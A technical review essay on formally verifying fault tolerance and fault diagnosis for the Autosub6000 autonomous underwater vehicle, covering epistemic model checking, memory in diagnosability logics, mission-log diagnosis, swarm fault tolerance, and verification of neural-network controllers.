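If the agents in the Autosub6000 model had full memory, any two histories that looked the same to an agent would end in the same local state. Memory could therefore remove some of the alternatives the agent has to consider, but it could not add any. A plain "knows" result would still hold, because a statement that is true in all the alternatives is true in those that remain. A "does not know" result might not hold, because it needs at least one alternative in which the statement is false, and memory may remove every such alternative.

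In the second specification, mission control would still know that one of the five faults had occurred, but it might also know which one. For example, the power node's message might put mission control into a distinct local state just before it entered `mte1`. If mission control remembered that state, it would know that the battery was low. Its inability to identify the fault may therefore be due to what the model stores rather than what the vehicle's sensors can detect.

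The obstacle formulas need separate checking because knowledge also appears in their triggering conditions. Suppose a faint echo can come from a shoal of fish or a solid object, but only a solid object produces two in a row. An echosounder without memory never knows the object is there, so the formula holds trivially. An echosounder with memory knows after the second echo, but it still sends the same messages, so the avoidance strategy may never know, and the formula fails.

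### Memory and deadlines in newer logics

Recent work on diagnosis builds full memory into the logic. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, writes diagnosability as `G(f → F K_a P f)`, where G means "always", F means "eventually", K_a means "observer a knows" and P means "now or at some time in the past". The formula means that whenever fault f occurs, observer a eventually knows that it has occurred. An observer with full memory never loses this knowledge.

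*Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how observers with and without memory differ. A system normally sends a signal at every step, but a fault blanks it for one step. An observer with memory knows about the fault from then on, while one without memory loses the knowledge as soon as the signal returns. The observer without memory could still satisfy the Autosub6000 formulas, which require only that the receiver know about the obstacle at some moment.

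The Autosub6000 formulas have no operator for the past, but `stopped` serves a similar purpose because the fault injection agent records in its own state that the fault has occurred. Bollig and colleagues show that a model checker needs such a record because two histories can end in the same system state even though a fault occurred in only one of them.

The newer logic can also set a deadline with `G(f → F_[0,D] K_a P f)`, which requires the observer to know about the fault within D steps. The Autosub6000 formulas use `AF`, which sets no deadline, but a finite model still limits the delay. If every run from a state must reach some condition, no run can visit the same state twice before reaching it, because it could then repeat that loop forever. The delay is therefore shorter than the number of reachable states, but here that allows up to 47 billion ticks, which is too long for a vehicle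 approaching an obstacle. There may be no limit at all if the engineer excludes unrealistic endless runs. Bollig describes a system in which the observer always learns of the fault eventually, but the delay can be arbitrarily long.

Diagnosis can also be defined for several observers, so that a fault counts as diagnosed once any one of them knows about it. Autosub6000 would then diagnose a low battery if its power node knew about it, even if mission control did not. But mission control chooses the response, so it matters which agent knows.

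Full memory can make checking computationally demanding. For one observer, one fault and a fixed deadline, an algorithm can decide diagnosability in polynomial time. It looks for two runs with the same observations, one with the fault and one without, much as the twin model does. More general formulas are harder to check. Bollig and colleagues proved that checking their logic is EXPSPACE-complete, even without formulas about what one agent knows about another's knowledge, so the computer memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. MCMAS avoids this growth by comparing only current local states, which helps to explain how it could check 85 specifications on a computer with 2 GB of memory.

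## How far the results reach the real vehicle

MCMAS checked a finite model that compilers had generated from Stateflow charts and mutated with thirteen faults. The real vehicle has motors, sensors and a network of control nodes running their own software. If the model allows everything the vehicle can do, a property that holds on every run of the model also holds for the vehicle. The model may allow more than that, because the vehicle's runs are still among those checked. But if the vehicle can do something that the model leaves out, the proof does not cover that behaviour.

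The low-power specification carries over to the real vehicle on these terms. The finding that mission control does not know which fault ended the mission is less certain to carry over, because runs that exist only in the model can remove knowledge that the real subsystem would have.

### The evidence for the model

Ezekiel and colleagues base their confidence in the model on advice from the vehicle's designers, extensive simulation, and the bugs they found and fixed. The designers' advice is probably the best safeguard against omissions, though the paper does not describe any review of the finished model. In simulation, which the team calls a "preliminary assurance", the model's builders check it against their own expectations, so they can miss something they have misunderstood about the vehicle. Fixing the bugs improved the model but did not test it against the vehicle.

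The team overstates the results in calling them "a genuine assessment of the reliability of Autosub6000" under degraded conditions. Engineers usually measure reliability as the probability of completing a mission, and the model contains no probabilities. It can show that a low battery leads to the right response, but not how often the battery will run low.

The team reported no design flaw in Autosub6000. The vehicle may handle the modelled faults well, or the model may omit the detail in which a flaw lies, and the published results fit both explanations. Testing the method on a known flaw would have helped to distinguish them. For instance, the team could have modelled the control logic behind the bug that left an earlier Autosub circling in 1999 and checked whether MCMAS found it.

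The team also did not check the code that runs on the control nodes. The vehicle could therefore misbehave even though the proof is correct for the model, for example if a comparison in the code is reversed or if two nodes exchange messages in an order that the charts do not allow.

The team also did not compare the model with sea trials. One way to do this is to translate a mission log into the model's events and check that the model allows each step. Any step it forbids would be behaviour missing from the model. Without such a comparison, nobody knows whether the 47 billion reachable states include the ones that Autosub6000 has actually been in.

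### Who the method is for

Ezekiel and colleagues present the method mainly as an aid for engineers refining a design. An engineer defines faults through a graphical interface, adapts ready-made formula patterns, and follows any failure through familiar charts. The team expects that someone assessing a new design would find bugs much as they did. This is a good answer to the complaint that their bugs were only in the model, because early in a project the model is the design, and an error corrected there never reaches the vehicle.

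There is less evidence that engineers would find the method easy. Some of the people who applied it had also built its tools, and they did not report testing it with other engineers or measuring the training or time it required. Automatic analysis also remains uncommon. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey of developers, 10% reported using it to check their models, compared with 30% who reported using testing. Only 3% reported using automatic analysis to check the autonomous functions themselves. Fewer than 40 people answered these questions, so the percentages are rough.

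### Diagnosis during a mission

A design-time check can establish whether the available evidence will always be enough to reveal a fault. Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada do this in *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking*, using the same principle as the twin model. But the check does not detect faults when they occur. A program has to do that during the mission by taking readings and interpreting them.

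Ernits, Dearden and Pebody were building such a program for Autosub6000 around Livingstone 2, NASA's diagnosis engine. Its model gives each component normal and faulty modes, and each mode limits the possible readings. When the readings conflict with the normal modes, the engine searches for a fault that would explain them. The group concentrated on faults that could drive the vehicle into the seabed, because such collisions had been a major cause of vehicle loss.

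Mission M012 shows why this is hard. In *Diagnosis of Autosub 6000 using Automatically Generated Software Models*, Ernits, Dearden and colleagues describe two occasions on that mission when the vehicle went deeper than its demanded depth. The first was not a fault. Mission control had fixed the angle of the stern plane, the control surface that makes the vehicle dive or climb, for a spiral descent to 1,000 m. In that mode the vehicle ignores the depth demand, which stayed at 200 m.

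On the second, the vehicle was following the seabed when the sensor that measures the stern plane's angle failed. The plane stuck in the down position and the vehicle dived. Mission control commanded a shallower depth, but the vehicle did not respond. It eventually exceeded its maximum depth and dropped its abort weights.

Telling the two dives apart requires knowing the vehicle's control mode. Mission control does not send its commands to the logger that supplies the diagnosis engine. It reports only the line of the mission script it is executing. Ernits and colleagues therefore generated a model of the script, from which the engine could infer the mode.

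They ran the engine on logs from eight missions, covering about 85 hours. It raised no false alarms, with or without the script model. Only the version with the script model detected the stuck stern plane. They also simulated the messages the vehicle would send acoustically to its ship, assuming none were lost.

| Seconds into the mission | Event |
|---|---|
| about 22,355 | Signs of the fault first appear in the log. |
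| 22,409 | The onboard version detects the fault. |
| about 22,417 | The vehicle drops its abort weights. |
| 22,469 | The version for the ship detects the fault. |

The lead was only eight seconds because the vehicle was already close to its maximum depth, the limit at which it drops its weights. If that limit had been deeper than the seabed, the vehicle would have hit the bottom before dropping them. The ship's version was slower mainly because the script line appeared in only one of five message types, sent in turn every 20 seconds.

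The 85 hours without a false alarm are useful evidence about the real vehicle, which the 2011 study lacks. The evidence that the engine catches faults is much narrower, since this comparison replayed old data and rests on one failure. *Automated Fault Diagnosis for an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (2013) later reported on using Livingstone 2 on board Autosub6000. The engine needed little enough computing power to run there, and it could diagnose real faults that might have caused the loss of the vehicle.

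The two approaches can support each other. A design-time check could have shown that depth readings and depth demands alone cannot reveal a stuck stern plane, and that adding the script line makes this possible. Ezekiel and colleagues describe nine faults, but none is a stuck stern plane, so their published results do not show how the modelled vehicle would respond to one.

### A new script for every mission

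Ernits and colleagues stress that Autosub6000 changes between missions. After a typical mission of 12 to 36 hours, the team may have only a few hours, while the batteries charge, to study the data, change the instruments and write a new script. According to the group's 2009 progress report, the settings for depth, position, mission control and aborts also change.

Verifying the model once therefore does not establish the results for every mission. The low-power result depends on the mission script, because operators choose which events trigger an alternative ending. If a new script leaves low power off the list, the old proof does not apply to that mission. Changes to the script affect the obstacle avoidance result less, because obstacle avoidance works below the level of the script, but it still depends on settings such as the minimum altitude. Ezekiel and colleagues do not say which script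 or settings their model represents.

Generating the diagnosis model from each new mission script deals with much of this problem, because the model then matches the mission about to start and nobody has to write it by hand at sea. Autosub scripts contain no loops, so a program can turn each block of commands into one state and link the states in order. The ship's version of the model can also jump to any state, because messages from the vehicle may get lost on the way to the ship.

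The same process can catch mistakes before launch. One rule requires the safe maximum depth to be less than the depth at which the abort weights drop. Another checks for commands that would take the vehicle below its permitted depth. Ernits and colleagues report that these checks had reduced errors in mission scripts by 2010. They describe script and configuration errors as a significant cause of failed or partly successful missions.

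The model generator must itself be verified, since a faulty generator would produce faulty models. The group also wanted to prove properties of the diagnosis engine's C++ code, but this was still an open problem in 2009.

The 2011 method might have fitted into the same routine. MCMAS checked all 85 specifications in under two hours, so a ship's computer could perhaps have repeated the check while the batteries charged, if a program had supplied the mission's part of the model. Ezekiel and colleagues do not report trying this.

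### From one vehicle to swarms

Ezekiel and Lomuscio published a 28-page journal account of their general method in 2017. By then Lomuscio was also working on swarms. The Autosub6000 model had a fixed list of 27 agents before the compiler added the faults, but designers of a swarm may not know how many robots will take part, so its protocol may have to work for anywhere from ten to ten thousand.

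In the same year, Kouvaros and Lomuscio published *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, which extended fault injection to systems of any size. They wrote one template for a working robot and another for a robot that may develop faults, then set the proportion of the second kind. A single check covers every swarm with that proportion.

They tried the method on the Alpha algorithm, which keeps a swarm of robots together. Each robot counts the neighbours within range. If it has too few, it turns round and heads back until it reconnects, then turns 90 degrees at random and carries on. The faults made robots choose the wrong direction, misjudge whether they were connected, or fail to change how they were moving. The specification required every working robot to know that it would keep regaining its connection, however long the swarm ran.

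The swarm passed with one robot in four liable to faults and failed with one in three. Kouvaros and Lomuscio describe it as tolerant below 33%, but they tested only proportions of the form 1/n, which leaves the range between 25% and 33% untested. The result is also limited to a small grid, 5 × 5 with edges that wrap round. In *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano then automated the search for the largest tolerable proportion.

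These methods still treated faults as possible events without assigning them probabilities. In 2020, Lomuscio and Pirovano's *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* gave each fault a probability that could depend on the robot's state and action. Its example was a swarm that gathers food. A searching robot has a 0.3 chance of finding food at each step and gives up after two failures, so a search succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. The injected fault makes a robot drop its food on the way home.

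Lomuscio and Pirovano calculated the highest probability that a swarm of any size could deliver two units of food within a given number of steps. This probability fell as the fault became more likely, and was zero if robots always dropped their food. With enough time, swarms with less severe faults could still reach a high probability, which Lomuscio and Pirovano take as a degree of resilience. But these figures are the best case over all the orders in which the robots might act, so a guarantee would need the lowest probability, which their logic can also express. The general problem is undecidable, so the program may never return an answer, although here it built the model in about 400 seconds and checked it in about five.

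### Marine vehicles in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on underwater vehicles covers several things that the 2011 study left out. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) combine three verification tools through one modelling language, RoboChart. The first tool handles timing, so a requirement can set a deadline, whereas the Autosub6000 formulas specified only that something would "eventually" happen. The second handles probabilities. The third, the theorem prover Isabelle, can reason about real numbers directly, so a quantity such as depth doesn't have to be reduced to a few predicates.

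Their case studies include a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English, and templates turn them into formulas. The results feed into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe. If the design changes but the requirements do not, the software can repeat the checks and update the argument automatically. That would suit a vehicle whose configuration changes often.

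Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, automate the modelling. They worked on another National Oceanography Centre vehicle, which has a safety component between its operator and its autopilot. An engineer writes the requirements, and language models generate the system and behaviour models. A model checker then looks for deadlocks and endless internal activity, and the language models use any counterexamples to make repairs. Links between requirements and model elements show what a changed requirement affects.

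In a study with six participants, this approach cut development time by a factor of 10 to 15. Ezekiel and colleagues had no comparable measurement. Freedom from deadlock is a limited guarantee, since a vehicle that always has a next step may still take the wrong one. Wei and colleagues found that dividing the work among several language-model agents reliably produced more valid models, but whether it also made the models' meaning more accurate depended on the language model.

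The review *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a shift from checking finished designs to generating controllers that meet a specification from the start. One planning system uses probabilistic model checking to help underwater vehicles collect data from sensor networks, and another framework includes deep-learning perception. But Yan et al. and Wei et al. both verify models, so the same gap remains between the model and the code running on the vehicle.

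### Controllers learned from data

The control logic in the 2011 model has named states, and an engineer can find the voltage at which mission control changes its behaviour. A neural network has no comparable list of states and thresholds. It turns real-valued inputs into outputs through many weighted sums, and training sets the weights. In a common design, each unit outputs its weighted sum x if x is positive and zero otherwise, written `y = max(0, x)`. The network's response can change wherever a unit switches on or off.

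A hundred such units have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, combinations of on and off, which is more than the 6.2 × 10²⁷ possible states of the Autosub6000 model. Training sets the boundaries between these combinations, so an engineer cannot pick good predicates by reading the design, and retraining moves the boundaries.

In 2017, Lomuscio and Lalit Maganti took a different route and translated the network itself into constraints. Suppose a unit's input x lies between −M and M. A variable d, which is either 0 or 1, records whether the unit is on, and four inequalities fix its output:

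`y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ x + M(1 − d),  y ≤ Md`

The constraints force y to equal x when d is 1 and to equal zero when d is 0. An engineer then adds the range of inputs to examine and an output that should never occur, such as a command to dive when the vehicle is already too deep. If a solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values are a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the network cannot produce that output for any input in the range.

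Lomuscio's group, including Pirovano, soon extended this approach to networks that control an agent over several steps. Verifying these networks also requires describing how the surroundings respond to each action, so a proof about a submarine with a learned controller would still depend on an accurate model of how the vehicle moves through water.
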